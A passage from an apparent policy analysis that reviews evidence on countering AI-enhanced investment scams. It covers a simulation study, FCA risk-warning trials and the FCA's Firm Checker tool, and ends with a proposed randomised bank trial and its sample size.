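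In the most relevant experiment, a Canadian simulation described in the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI and Retail Investing Scams and Countermeasures* (2024), participants invested 22% more in AI-enhanced scams than in conventional ones. Teaching people about scams beforehand, which the researchers called inoculation, reduced investment in the fraudulent opportunities by 10%. A simulated browser plug-in that flagged high-risk opportunities reduced it by 31%. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, from Ontario's securities regulator, the OSC, reports the same results.

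If people put $100 into a conventional scam, they would put $122 into the AI version. The lesson would bring that down to about $110, cancelling only about half of the extra risk from AI. The plug-in would bring it down to about $84, less than they would put into the conventional scam.

An FCA campaign is more like the lesson than the plug-in, because people see it before they encounter a scam and have to remember it later. The plug-in warned participants automatically at the moment of decision. Firm Checker gives similar information, but only to people who think to use it, so the 31% figure is weak evidence of how much the tool would help in practice. The participants were also not investing their savings with a persuasive caller on the line. Karen sent her money despite her bank's warnings.

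The FCA has run its own experiments on lawful but high-risk investments. In *Improving outcomes for consumers considering investing in high-risk investments*, Delias, Farghly and colleagues found that clearer risk warnings and added decision points made participants less likely to recommend the investment to a friend. In a related test that included a time delay, fewer people declared themselves eligible to buy such products. The FCA's *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* adds that the clearer warnings improved people's understanding of risk. These results support slowing people down, but the researchers did not measure losses to fraud, and fraudsters would not include risk warnings in their promotions.

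There is less evidence from real investors. In *Investors save £2m by spotting scam early warning signs*, Bahr reported the FCA's claim that people had saved more than £2 million in a year by calling the regulator before they lost money. That is less than investment fraud victims lost in an average day in 2025. The callers were already suspicious, so many of them might have kept their money without calling.

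Comparing people who use Firm Checker with people who don't would have the same problem, because cautious people are more likely to check. A bank could avoid it with a randomised trial. When customers first pay a new investment company, the bank would show half of them, chosen at random, a prompt to use Firm Checker, and later compare fraud losses in the two groups. If one in 200 of these payments were fraudulent and the prompt cut that to one in 250, the bank would need about 70,000 payments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
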